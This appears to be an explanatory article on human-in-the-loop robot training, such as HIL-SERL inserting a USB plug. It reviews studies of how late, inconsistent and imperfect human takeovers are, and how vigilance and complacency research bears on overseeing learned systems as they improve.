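# What imperfect human corrections in robot training show about human oversight of learned systems

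## How people correct robots while they learn

Human-in-the-loop robot learning is a family of training methods in which a person watches a robot attempt a task, takes the controls when the attempt goes wrong, and then gives them back. A learning program uses the record of these interventions to change how the robot behaves next time. Researchers have used such methods to teach robot arms to assemble computer parts and cars to weave between obstacles. The overseer of a learned system is the person who watches it and may stop or correct it. The overseer of a robot in training is also its corrector, because their actions at the controls become training data.

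### One training session

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used their system, HIL-SERL, to train a robot arm to pick up a loose USB cable, push its plug into a slot on a computer motherboard and let go. Two cameras on the wrist and one at the side film the scene. The arm receives ten commands a second, and each attempt, or episode, lasts at most twelve seconds (120 commands). A person stands by with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that can move and turn the arm in any direction.

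In one possible episode on this bench, the gripper closes on the plug at a slant. By the fourth second, the plug is scraping along the rim of the slot and the arm keeps pushing. The corrector moves the SpaceMouse, which overrides the robot's commands. The corrector backs the plug out, straightens it and lets go of the controller after three seconds. The robot then continues and seats the plug in the tenth second. The moment the corrector takes control is an intervention, or takeover. The corrective action is what the corrector then does with the controller.

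HIL-SERL uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning with its own terms for these parts of the process. The *state* is the information the robot has at a given instant: the camera images and the position, speed and contact forces of its hand. The *action* is the command for the next tenth of a second, which combines a movement with an instruction to open, close or hold the gripper. The *policy* is the learned rule, here a neural network, that maps states to actions. The *reward* is a number that the policy is trained to increase. For the USB task, it is positive when the plug is in and the gripper has let go, and zero otherwise, apart from a small deduction that discourages needless gripper movements. A reward like this, which does not depend on when or how the overseer intervened, is called a *task reward*.

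A *discount factor* makes later rewards count for less. Luo and colleagues set it at 0.98 per step for the USB task. If success pays 1, then success 25 steps away is worth 0.98²⁵, or about 0.60, and success 50 steps away about 0.36, so a policy gains by being quick. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$, $a_t$ and $r$ are the state, action and reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

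Almost every step earns nothing, so the learning program needs some way to tell a good push from a bad one long before the plug goes in. It uses a *critic*, a second network that estimates how much discounted reward will follow from taking an action in a given state. That estimate is the action's *value*, written $Q(s,a)$. After a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the program nudges $Q(s,a)$ toward

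$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where $a'$ is the action the current policy would choose next. Once the plug has gone in, the value of the final step rises toward 1. Further updates lift the step before it toward 0.98 and the one before that toward 0.96, and credit for the success seeps back through the episode. The policy meanwhile shifts toward the actions that the critic rates highly.

The program repeatedly draws data for these updates from a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps. Each entry records a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed. The update works no matter who chose the action, so the buffer can hold the corrector's three seconds at the SpaceMouse along with the robot's seven seconds.

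### What a takeover can teach

A robot can learn from a human takeover in several ways. In *Q-OIL*, a study of how real people intervene, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) sort earlier methods by whether they copy the corrective actions, turn the intervention itself into a reward, or use the whole episode for reinforcement learning.

The first approach was to train a policy only to imitate recorded demonstrations. Such a policy tends to drift, because a small error takes it into a state that no demonstration contained, where it makes a larger one. In theory, its total shortfall can grow with the square of the episode's length. An algorithm called DAgger reduced this to linear growth by having an expert say what to do in the states the learner itself had reached. But while DAgger collected those answers, control switched between the expert and the learner at each step, roughly by a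 weighted coin toss. A human expert performs badly under these conditions, like a driver whose steering wheel works only some of the time, and the recorded answers are worse as a result.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) instead gives the person full control. The expert takes over when they judge that the robot has entered an unsafe state, and hands control back once it is safe again. Only the actions from these recoveries are added to the training set. On the USB bench, that would mean about thirty state-action pairs from the corrector's three seconds, and none from the forty steps that led to the problem. The method works only if the corrective actions are worth copying.

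Robots can also learn from the timing of a takeover. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, kept imitation but gave more weight to corrective actions and less to the robot's steps just before each takeover, reasoning that the person must have thought the robot was about to fail. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, based the entire reward on timing. The step just before a takeover earns −1 and every other step earns 0, so nobody has to define or detect success. In the USB episode, the fortieth step would earn −1, and the critic's updates would spread that penalty backward, so that an action ten steps earlier that reliably led to the same takeover would end up with a value of about −0.82. *Intervention avoidance* means training a policy to make interventions rare by penalizing each one.

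The argument for RLIF is that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. The RLIF paper gives the example of a safety driver in a self-driving car who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, but one that is penalized for the takeover has an incentive to avoid the situation altogether. RLIF therefore depends more on when people intervene than on how well they steer. It can learn from someone who steers clumsily, provided that this person is more likely to step in when the robot is doing badly, but it would learn much less from a superb operator who took over at random moments.

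HIL-SERL uses neither the copying nor the penalty. It stores the corrector's steps as experience, and the critic rates them by their results. The corrector's actions gain value if, for example, backing the plug out and straightening it leads to a seated plug, but not if the corrector fumbles and the episode runs out. These uses of corrections can also be combined. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which also tests a USB insertion, gives 10 points for success and deducts 1 for the step before a takeover.

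### The HIL-SERL loop

HIL-SERL has become a common starting point for later work, so its training procedure is worth following in order.

1. The operator steers the arm by hand to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one, which takes around five minutes. From these the researchers train a *success classifier*, a network that looks at camera images and decides whether the task is done. It supplies the task reward. For the USB task it uses only the side camera and is right 96% of the time.
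2. The operator then performs the whole task 20 to 30 times. These recordings fill a first store, the demonstration buffer.
3. The robot starts practising under its current policy. Each step goes into a second store, the RL buffer, together with the classifier's verdict.
4. When the corrector takes over, the system saves the human-controlled steps in both buffers. The steps that the policy chose before and after the takeover go into the RL buffer only.
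5. A separate process trains all the while. It draws half of every batch from each buffer, updates the critic and the policy, and periodically sends the new policy to the robot.
6. The corrector steps in often at first and less often as the policy improves.

The equal draw in the fifth step weights human data heavily. Suppose the demonstration buffer holds 5,000 steps and the RL buffer 50,000. A step from one of the original demonstrations is then drawn ten times as often as a step the policy chose, and a step from a takeover, which sits in both buffers, eleven times as often. This helps early on, when the robot seldom succeeds unaided, but it also replays the flaws in a correction more than almost anything else. Luo and colleagues warn HIL-SERL operators against persistently giving long interventions that carry the task through to success, because these inflate the critic's estimates early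 in training and can make learning unstable. They advise making short, specific corrections and letting the robot explore in between.

The classifier's output also depends on people, because the operator gathered the examples. But the operator did so before training began, without hurry and without a scraping plug to watch. Taking over too late or too often during training does not change what the side camera shows at the end. Training on the USB task took two and a half hours and about 50,000 recorded steps, after which the policy succeeded in all 100 test attempts.

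### Protection and instruction

A person correcting a robot while it learns must prevent immediate harm, such as a bent connector, a dented car or a failed delivery, and also provide data for training the next policy. Liu and colleagues explicitly ask operators to do both. In their system, the operator's interventions keep a working robot's tasks on track and also serve as the signal for improving it. In HG-DAgger, the expert who provides the data is also responsible for safety during training.

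One person usually does these jobs, but they can be divided. When Kelly and colleagues moved from simulation to a real car, they used two people. A safety driver monitored the vehicle throughout, while a second driver, who could see simulated obstacles on the road, gave corrections through an extra steering wheel and set of pedals. In HIL-SERL, the arm's low-level controller provides part of the protection by limiting how hard the arm can press while the policy tries things out. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), existing methods generally leave monitoring, timing and correction to the operator. In its own design, a second learned program handles the timing, the corrective action and the return of control, with human takeover kept as a safety backstop.

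The two jobs can also call for different behaviour. Someone who cares only about the connector will take over at the first sign of a slant, but someone who cares about the lesson may let the robot scrape for a moment, because a robot that is always rescued early has no chance to learn whether it could have recovered. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, saw this hesitation in people supervising simulated cars in traffic. Some watched a mistake develop slowly and seem to have waited to see whether the car would correct itself. Others did not react in time, and a few took control when a crash was already unavoidable.

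A late takeover can fail both to prevent a crash and to teach the robot how to avoid the next one. Zhu and colleagues describe a robot that veers off its path and a supervisor who grabs the controls just before it hits a tree. Had the supervisor been a moment slower, the robot would have crashed. The recording shows how to swerve away from a tree but not how to stay on the path, so the robot will probably veer off again and need another rescue. Penalizing the takeover does not fix this by itself, because the penalty applies to the last step before the supervisor acted, well after the original mistake, and the learning program has to work out which earlier action was at fault. Late corrections have some value, since a robot does sometimes need to get away from a tree, but Zhu and colleagues found that policies learned less from them overall than from prompt ones. Kelly and colleagues had already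 conceded, in a footnote, that HG-DAgger does not suit settings where the expert cannot quickly spot danger and respond.

Timing and skill are separate sources of error when a person corrects a robot. Teegavarapu and colleagues model the corrector with two functions, one that decides when to intervene and another that decides what to do next. People tend to step in only after progress has stalled, and their corrective actions are often worse than the best available. Zhang and colleagues also found that the same operator, shown the same video again, marks a different moment for the takeover.

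### Robots alone, or anything that people supervise

Some of these problems are specific to robots. If a robot carries out ten commands a second, a person who takes one second to react will respond ten actions late. A SpaceMouse is also an awkward way to control a robot holding a plug. Someone who grades a chatbot's answer can read it twice and doesn't have to operate a controller.

Other parts of the process would be the same if the robot arm were a program. A person judges the system's behaviour from outside, decides when to object and offers a correction that may be worse than what the system would have found itself. A training procedure then uses the objection and the correction to change later behaviour. The question is which findings about correctors apply only to robots and which apply to any learned system that people supervise.

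The best guide to whether a finding applies beyond robots is the mechanism behind it. An effect caused by reaction time or a clumsy controller should be limited to robots and software that acts just as fast, but there is no obvious reason to expect the same limit for an effect caused by treating the overseer's silence as approval. Some differences between settings may make the problems worse outside robotics. For example, Kelly and colleagues assume that the human expert sees more of the situation than the learner does. This is reasonable for a driver supervising a small neural network, but much less so for someone skimming the work of a software agent that has read ten thousand files.

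Robots are a good place to begin because their tasks often have an outcome that anyone can check, such as whether a plug is in its slot. This check doesn't depend on the corrections the overseer gave, so the overseer's mistakes can be measured separately from the robot's.

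## How late, how inconsistent and how good human corrections are

An operator who sees the same robot failure several times may choose different moments to take over. Before designing GAINS, Zhang and colleagues collected 100 videos of a general-purpose robot policy called π0 failing at 52 tasks. They had two operators watch each video five times and mark when they would take over. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 39% of the marks differed by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 frames, or over 3.3 seconds.

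On the USB bench, 10 frames correspond to about three commands and 100 frames to 33, more than a quarter of the longest possible episode.

The replay study involved only two people, who were watching videos, with no robot to control and no connector to protect. After the first viewing, they knew how each attempt ended. Memory may have made their later marks more consistent, in which case live takeovers would be more scattered. But a live operator might also concentrate harder, which could reduce the scatter. The study measured only scatter, and nobody established when the operators should have taken over, so the marks could all be late, or all early, without changing the figures.

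### Waiting for a stall

Researchers often test learning algorithms with a simulated person, because real people are slow and expensive. In some simulations, the person takes over when the robot's action is much worse than the best one. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked whether real people behave this way. Eight participants, all familiar with steering robots remotely, each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while HIL-SERL trained it. They watched two camera views and took over with a SpaceMouse. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 recorded steps, some 40,000 of them under human control.

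To score the takeovers, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task, along with a critic. The critic gives the value of an action, $Q^*(s,a)$, and the value of a state, $V^*(s)$, assuming the reference policy acts from then on. Only success earns a reward, so a state $d$ steps from the goal is worth about $\gamma^d$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, set to 0.99. That is 0.82 at twenty steps and 0.90 at eleven.

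If people reacted to single bad actions, the robot's actions at the moment of takeover should compare worse with the best available action than its actions at other times. They compared almost equally well. The difference lay in the recent past: before a takeover, the value of the state had levelled off or dropped. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore base the decision to intervene on recent progress, meaning the change in the state's value over the last $k$ steps:

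$$\Delta_t = V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k}).$$

In their model, the person intervenes at step $t$ with probability $\alpha$ if $\Delta_t$ is below a threshold $\delta$, and with probability $\beta$ otherwise. These probabilities allow for people acting differently in the same situation. The researchers fitted one set of parameters to all participants and tasks, and the best fit had $k=9$, $\delta=-0.158$, $\alpha$ about 0.60 and $\beta$ about 0.38.

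Because the threshold is negative, standing still does not by itself raise the odds of an intervention in the fitted model; the value has to fall. For example, a robot that was twenty steps from the goal would have to slip to more than forty steps away within nine steps. The researchers use the word "stall", but their model is closer to a description of a person who waits for a setback before intervening.

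The model predicts when people intervene better than the alternatives do, but most of what determines the exact moment is still unexplained. On data not used to fit it, the model identified 61% of the steps at which people intervened, and 17.5% of the steps it flagged were real interventions. A rule based on the current action identified 45%, and 11% of its flags were right. Random guessing at the observed intervention rate scored 8% on both measures.

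A simulated person can be useful without getting each moment right, if it leads researchers to the same conclusions as real people would. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four participants supervise the training of six learning methods on two simulated tasks, 48 runs in all, and ranked the methods by final success. Replacing the participants with the progress-based model gave the same ranking (a rank correlation of 1.0), which a random ordering would match only once in 720 tries on average. The other two simulated people produced different rankings. The one that reacted to single bad actions favoured HG-DAgger, and the one with random timing improved the results of HIL-SERL. But the participants' ranking comes from four people and two tasks, and another four people might have produced a different one. Matching rankings also do not mean that the success rates match.

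A much larger group also tended to make corrections late. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people from a university community. Each participant spent an hour beside a real robot arm that was putting shaped blocks into matching holes, and could grab the gripper and move it at any time. Many waited until the end of the movement. Early corrections made up only 6.5% of the data, too few to analyse separately. Some of this lateness must come from the task, since the robot was sometimes heading for a point only slightly off target, an error nobody can see until the block is near the hole.

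Wang and colleagues also trained a network to predict when people would step in. Its predictions were better with seven features of the robot's motion than with one measure of efficiency, and they improved when the team removed the distance to the goal. They conclude that people attend more to whether the robot is moving as expected than to how far it has to go, and that the decision to step in depends on the history of the movement. The comparison supports the first conclusion more directly than the second, because both versions of the network received the whole movement.

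People may correct a robot late for several reasons. Zhu and colleagues assume that a person keeps a running total of the robot's recent errors and steps in when the total passes a personal limit, which is higher when the person is distracted. If so, even an attentive person acts late when each error is small. Other people wait on purpose, like the supervisors who gave Zhu and colleagues' simulated cars a chance to recover.

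Waiting before intervening can be good judgement. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. Participants could intervene once per tunnel, by marking a place for the robot to drive to, and until they did, they all saw the same recorded run. The researchers built a failure into each run and set the reference moment for intervening at ten seconds after the robot got stuck. Novices intervened earliest, citing obvious signs such as a robot stopped at a wall. People with more experience intervened later and closer to the reference moment, because they gave the robot time to recover on its own.

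The researchers then ran each simulation forward to measure the intervention's effect. The robot explored more ground after the more experienced people stepped in than it did alone. After novices stepped in, the difference was not statistically significant. In one tunnel the robot did better without human help, because its mistake came near the end of the run and few participants caught it. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 and the most experienced group rated theirs at 6.8, so confidence did not indicate how much an intervention would help. The most experienced group had only five members, and marking a point on a map is much easier than steering an arm, so the study is better evidence about when to intervene than about how well people correct.

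### How good the corrective actions are

Teegavarapu and colleagues used the same reference critic to grade what people did once they had control. Let $n(s,a)$ be the number of steps to the goal if the person takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the reference policy then finishes the task. Because $Q^*(s,a)$ is roughly $\gamma^{n(s,a)}$, the critic's output can be converted into steps, and the score of an action is

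$$\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}=\frac{\log_\gamma Q^*(s,a)}{\log_\gamma Q^*(s,a^*)},$$

where $a^*$ is what the reference policy would have done. A perfect action scores 1. An action that turns a twenty-step finish into a thirty-step finish scores 1.5. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrective actions 3.16, and the corrective actions were worse than demonstrations for every one of the eight participants.

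The gap between demonstrations and corrections may have causes other than carelessness. The score is an average of ratios, so small fumbles near the goal can dominate it. Losing four steps scores 1.2 when the goal is twenty steps away but 3 when it is two steps away. People also take over in positions they would never have got into themselves, where there are more ways to go wrong.

A second score rates the whole takeover by dividing the number of steps by which the robot got closer to the goal by the number of steps the person took. A thirty-step takeover that brings the robot fifteen steps closer scores 0.5, and the reference policy would score about 1. Of the human takeovers, 83% scored below 1 and 30.1% scored below zero, meaning that the robot was further from the goal at the end of the takeover than at the start.

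For oversight, the more important comparison is with what the robot would have done alone. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared the critic's value for the human action with its value for the robot's own action in the same state. The human action had the higher value in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant, compared with the 50% expected from choosing between the two at random.

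This count probably understates how much people helped, because it ignores how much better or worse each action was. Someone who does slightly worse than the robot half the time but stops it from dropping the object the other half is very useful. The critic may also score people too low, since its estimates are least reliable for moves that its own policy seldom made. Its scores are also based on an expert policy taking over after the action, whereas the person was handing control back to a robot still in training. Setting the arm down in an easy position may score worse because it takes extra time, yet still be the right action when a less skilled robot takes over next.

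Teegavarapu and colleagues also found, third, that corrections differ from what the robot eventually learns. In the states where people had intervened, the fully trained policy's action usually differed from the human's, and the critic rated it at least as highly. People and policy both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time, so the researchers think the actions differed mainly because people and policy were solving the task in different ways. For example, a person may steer toward a grasp from the left while the policy is learning to grasp from the right. The person cannot see which approach the policy is learning, so even a sound correction may pull the policy away from it.

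People are also more consistent in some parts of a task than in others. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, measured this for an arm that picks up a decorative Chinese knot and hangs it on a hook. They fitted a normal distribution to the human actions in 20 demonstrations and computed its entropy in each state, which measures how widely the actions spread. In the simplest case, where the spread $\sigma(s)$ is the same in all $d$ dimensions of the action, the entropy is

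$$H(s)=\frac{d}{2}\ln\!\left(2\pi e\,\sigma(s)^2\right).$$

Entropy was low while people were picking up the knot and high in states that called for precision. Zhao and colleagues take high entropy as a sign that people are unsure and that their actions there are poor guides. That is plausible for a floppy knot and a small hook, but a single normal distribution also has a large spread when half the demonstrations approach from the left and half from the right, even if each person knew what to do. The measurement also comes from planned demonstrations of one task. Takeovers might well be even less consistent, since corrective actions scored much worse than demonstrations in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues.

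The operator's skill also matters. In another of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, pushing a T-shaped block into place, a skilled operator averaged 99 steps per successful attempt, compared with 125 for an unskilled one.

Humanoid robots have the hardest controls to master. *ROVE* (2026) trained a humanoid with dexterous hands to wipe a whiteboard and to put bread in a toaster. When a supervisor spotted trouble, they paused the robot, and a second person wearing a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment copied its pose as closely as possible before control switched over. Even skilled operators then hesitated, pulled the hand back or spent time getting used to the robot's position. *ROVE* calls this period the adaptation stage and separates it from the recovery that follows. The operators could not feel what the robot's hands touched, and their movements did not map exactly onto its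 joints. The takeovers could also be late. In the toaster task, they came mainly after the robot had failed to insert the bread three to five times.

Training results suggest that this early fumbling matters. In both tasks, a policy that imitated everything the operators did after taking over performed worse than one trained on demonstrations alone, and it often hesitated as the operators had. In a second test, on the whiteboard task, the researchers varied when the training program started treating a takeover as recovery. Moving that point from the end of the adaptation stage to the start of the takeover cut success from 65% to 50%, with other settings equal. Each policy had twenty trials, so the difference is three trials, which is weaker evidence than the comparison with demonstrations.

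A slow, clumsy takeover can still succeed. In *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark built from takeovers of a simulated arm, the operator does not choose when to take over. The protocol picks ten random points within a set stretch of each failed attempt, and one operator with a SpaceMouse has up to 90 seconds to complete the task from each. The benchmark accepts only successful takeovers, and it rejected none. With enough time, a practised person can therefore rescue a robot from positions they did not choose. The scores from Teegavarapu and colleagues show that the recovery may take a long time and may first set the task back.

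Most of these figures describe people who already knew the equipment. The eight participants in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues had steered robots before, and *ROVE* reports fumbling even among experts. Newcomers would probably do worse at the controls, as Zhao and colleagues' unskilled operator did. The study with 120 participants is the main exception, but its participants moved the arm by hand instead of using a controller.

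### Which errors average out

Some of these errors matter less as corrections accumulate. Suppose a corrector's takeovers come $b$ seconds late on average and vary around that average with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the takeovers are independent, the average delay over $N$ of them is

$$b \pm \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

With $b=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$, a single takeover could easily be early or 1.5 seconds late, but the average delay across 100 takeovers is 0.5 seconds, give or take 0.1. The scatter is *random error*, which varies without pattern and averages out over many corrections. The half-second delay is *systematic error*, which recurs in the same kind of situation, so collecting more data gives a more precise estimate of it but does not reduce it.

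The clearest case of random error is in Zhang and colleagues' replay study, where the same person gave different answers to the same video. Some of the fumbling at the controls is probably random too, such as overshooting the slot to the left on one attempt and to the right on the next. Random error averages out only if the robot gets many corrections in similar situations, but it may get very few for a rare kind of failure.

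People systematically wait for the robot to stall before they take over. The pattern held for every participant and every task in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues. Because these takeovers come after things have been going badly for a while, collecting more of them would not average out the delay. Waiting can be sensible, as it was for the experienced operators in the tunnels, but a sensible delay is as misleading as a lazy one for a learner that treats the takeover as the moment of the mistake.

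The adaptation stage is also systematic, since it recurs at the start of takeovers. Delays caused by a blocked view are systematic too. If the gripper hides a USB slot at the same point in every attempt, the corrector will be late at that point every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that delays from a blocked view are why a method relying on takeover timing did badly on their real USB task, where the operator could not always see the plug and the slot.

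The disagreement that Zhao and colleagues measured occurs in predictable places. Within those places, the average action is still useful if the actions scatter evenly around a good one, but not if they scatter around a bad one or around two good ones with an obstacle in between.

Differences between people can average out or bias the data, depending on how many people correct the robot. If fifty people do, one person's preference for grasping from the left may cancel out another's preference for the right. But a single person often supervises a whole training run, as in Teegavarapu and colleagues' experiments on a real robot arm, and then that person's preferences and level of patience affect all the data.

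Zhao and colleagues wrote a procedure for when their operators should intervene. Operators were to complete the task themselves for the first three to five episodes. After that, if the robot made a serious deviation, they were to let it run until time was up, and to step in earlier only if the same deviation happened twice in the same place. Zhao and colleagues kept the procedure as a guideline, but conceded that operators could not realistically follow it to the letter while the robot was moving.

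## What happens to the overseer as the system improves

Near the end of a training session on the USB bench, the robot rarely fails to seat a plug. The corrector, who was busy at the start, is now tired and watching for the next failure. Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted a model of takeovers that does not account for changes in the corrector during the session, but research on other kinds of monitoring suggests that the corrector does change.

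### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his clock test, people watched a pointer step around a dial and reported the occasional double step. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later experiments found that at least half of the eventual decline occurs within the first 15 minutes. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

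They still disagree about what causes it. Signal detection theory describes a watcher with two quantities. Sensitivity is how far apart targets and non-targets seem, relative to how much each impression varies:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{target}}-\mu_{\text{non-target}}}{\sigma}.$$

Watchers can detect fewer targets because their sensitivity drops or because their criterion rises, meaning that they want more evidence before reporting a target. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) discusses a simpler possibility, that people stop looking. In the data, a spell of looking away is hard to tell from a drop in sensitivity combined with a rise in the criterion.

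How to keep a robot's corrector alert depends on the cause of the decline. A closer camera view of the slot might make up for lower sensitivity, and a reminder that needless takeovers do little harm might lower the criterion, but neither would help a corrector who is reading their phone. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to be attentive had no effect.

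Almost nobody has measured how fatigue changes takeovers during robot training, and the laboratory curve may not apply there. A corrector at the USB bench handles the controls, sees how each attempt ends and gets a pause whenever someone resets the bench, all of which resemble Mackworth's remedies. Practice with the SpaceMouse may also improve the corrective actions while attention gets worse. The effect of fatigue is hard to measure because the robot is changing too. Takeovers become rarer when the robot improves, but also when the corrector stops noticing its mistakes, and the intervention rate alone can't separate the two. Testing the robot without a corrector shows whether it has improved, but not which mistakes the corrector missed during training.

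Some researchers assume a fatigue curve instead. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) trains a program to divide decisions between a machine and a simulated expert, whose accuracy rises as they warm up and then falls as their workload accumulates. Only the cases handed to the expert add to this workload. That is reasonable for an expert who never sees the other cases, but a robot's corrector watches every episode, and watching was the whole task in Mackworth's experiments.

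The closest workplace evidence comes from people who supervise automated vehicles. In a survey for *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (2025), 43.8% of driverless taxi test operators said they felt bored and tired after an hour. The survey did not count the hazards they missed, but in driving simulators, people supervising a partly automated car spot fewer hazards as the drive goes on.

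### Rare failures

People are also more likely to miss things they seldom see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this on breast-screening specialists at a city hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists. About 1% of the cases in that workload showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 inserted cases in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were obvious enough for all six to find.

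Besides the difference in how rare cancer was, the radiologists in the second setting knew they were in an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so motivation probably does not explain the extra misses there. False alarms were also less common in the clinic, at 20% against 27%. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with people wanting more evidence before reporting cancer when they rarely see it. A corrector who has just watched 200 good insertions may likewise want more evidence that the next one is going wrong, and would then take over later or not at all.

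The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several failed remedies, including showing searchers which parts of a display they had not looked at and making them wait before answering. In their own study, students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only one display in ten contained a T. The students found a larger share of the Ts in the original displays when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and revealed the answer after each extra one. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each depended on how often it had appeared in the extra displays.

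Airports already project fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, mainly to train and check the screeners. Failures could be staged on the USB bench in the same way, for example by making the robot press a slanted plug against the rim. The corrector would probably get better at noticing slanted plugs, but not at noticing kinds of failure that nobody had thought to stage. Adding known targets also may not be the best use of people's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding targets was no better than screening each image twice.

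People who correct robots may have an advantage over radiologists because they see frequent errors at first. According to the National Academies' chapter, people who start with frequent signals later detect more than people who start with rare ones, even after signals become rare for both. Someone who supervises the robot during its first hour, when it makes many mistakes, may therefore stay alert longer than a colleague who takes over once the robot works well.

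### Trust in a system that usually works

Reliable machines can make people less watchful even when failures are no rarer than before. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions and missed some. The routine's reliability stayed constant for one group and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the other. After about 20 minutes, the group with constant reliability was much worse at catching the malfunctions the routine missed.

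The difference disappeared when monitoring was the participants' only task. A corrector who only watches one robot may therefore be fairly safe from this kind of complacency, while someone who supervises several robots or answers messages between episodes is not. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports complacency in both experts and novices and concludes that practice does not eliminate it.

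In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), the automation's initial reliability affected how much people trusted it, but their trust did not follow later changes in reliability, even with immediate feedback on performance. A robot in training changes all the time. Early failures might leave the corrector usefully wary, but someone who first works with the robot when it performs well might keep trusting it after an update makes it worse.

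A person who has been watching passively may also respond badly when the system fails. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) calls this the out-of-the-loop problem, in which operators of automated systems that rarely fail can have trouble working out what went wrong and choosing what to do. The last corrections of a training run may therefore be poor as well as few.

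Partly automated cars steer themselves but require the driver to supervise constantly, and some check for this by measuring the force on the steering wheel. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024) notes that drivers can defeat the check by placing an object on the wheel. Force on the wheel is only loosely related to whether anyone is watching the road.

### Fewer missed failures, but a larger share

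In a hypothetical example, a robot improves while its operator gets worse at catching its failures. Early in training, the robot fails once in 20 episodes and the operator catches 95% of the failures. Later, it fails once in 2,000 episodes and the operator catches 70%.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that fail | 5% | 0.05% |
| Failures the operator catches | 95% | 70% |
| Episodes with a takeover | 4.75% | 0.035% |
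| Episodes with a missed failure | 0.25% | 0.015% |
| Failures that pass as approved | 5% | 30% |

Protection has improved, because missed failures have become about 17 times rarer even though the operator is less alert. Even if the operator left the room, the late robot would produce fewer missed failures than the early one did with the operator watching. But a robot that works well is also used more. Running 17 such robots would bring the number of missed failures back to about its original level, and the remaining failures could be more serious than the early ones.

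The same change is bad for instruction. In 20,000 early episodes, the operator catches 950 of 1,000 failures. In 20,000 late episodes, the operator catches seven of only ten failures, and the other three are recorded as if the operator had approved them. Counting takeovers also overstates the robot's progress, because takeovers have become about 136 times rarer while failures have become only 100 times rarer.

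### Letting a machine decide when help is needed

The main response to these problems is to stop relying on a person to notice trouble. *Attune* (2026), a tool for studying the attention of remote robot operators, distinguishes operators who watch camera feeds continuously for long periods from those who respond to alerts. Both ways of working are already in use. In robot training, alerts require a program that can recognize trouble.

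Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, added such a program to HIL-SERL, and it attempts the rescue as well. Before training starts, a network learns to score progress from recorded attempts. Its targets rise evenly from 0 to 1 over a successful attempt and stay at 0 throughout a failed one. During training, the monitor predicts how the scene will look after the robot's next action, estimates the value of that scene and calculates how far recent progress has fallen short:

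$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\,\bigl(\epsilon-\Delta V_{t-i}\bigr).$$

Here $V_t$ is the progress score, $\Delta V$ is its change over one step, and $\epsilon$, set at 0.005, is the minimum progress expected per step. The sum covers the last eight steps, and $\gamma_r=0.9$ gives the latest ones more weight. Under the published threshold, the monitor intervenes when its estimate of $R_t$ reaches zero, which means weighted recent progress has dropped to 0.005 per step. A successful attempt of 42 steps gains about 0.024 per step on average, so the monitor intervenes when the robot slows to about a fifth of that pace. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' fitted model, people wait until the robot has lost some of its progress.

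The monitor then searches a memory of 120 to 240 situations from earlier attempts at the task. It picks the one most similar to the current situation and uses a better position that the robot reached later in that attempt as the target. A recovery policy moves the arm toward this target for eight commands, and these steps go into the replay buffer. Across five tasks, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% with ordinary HIL-SERL to 14.6%, while average success rose from 81% to 88%, with 20 test episodes per task.

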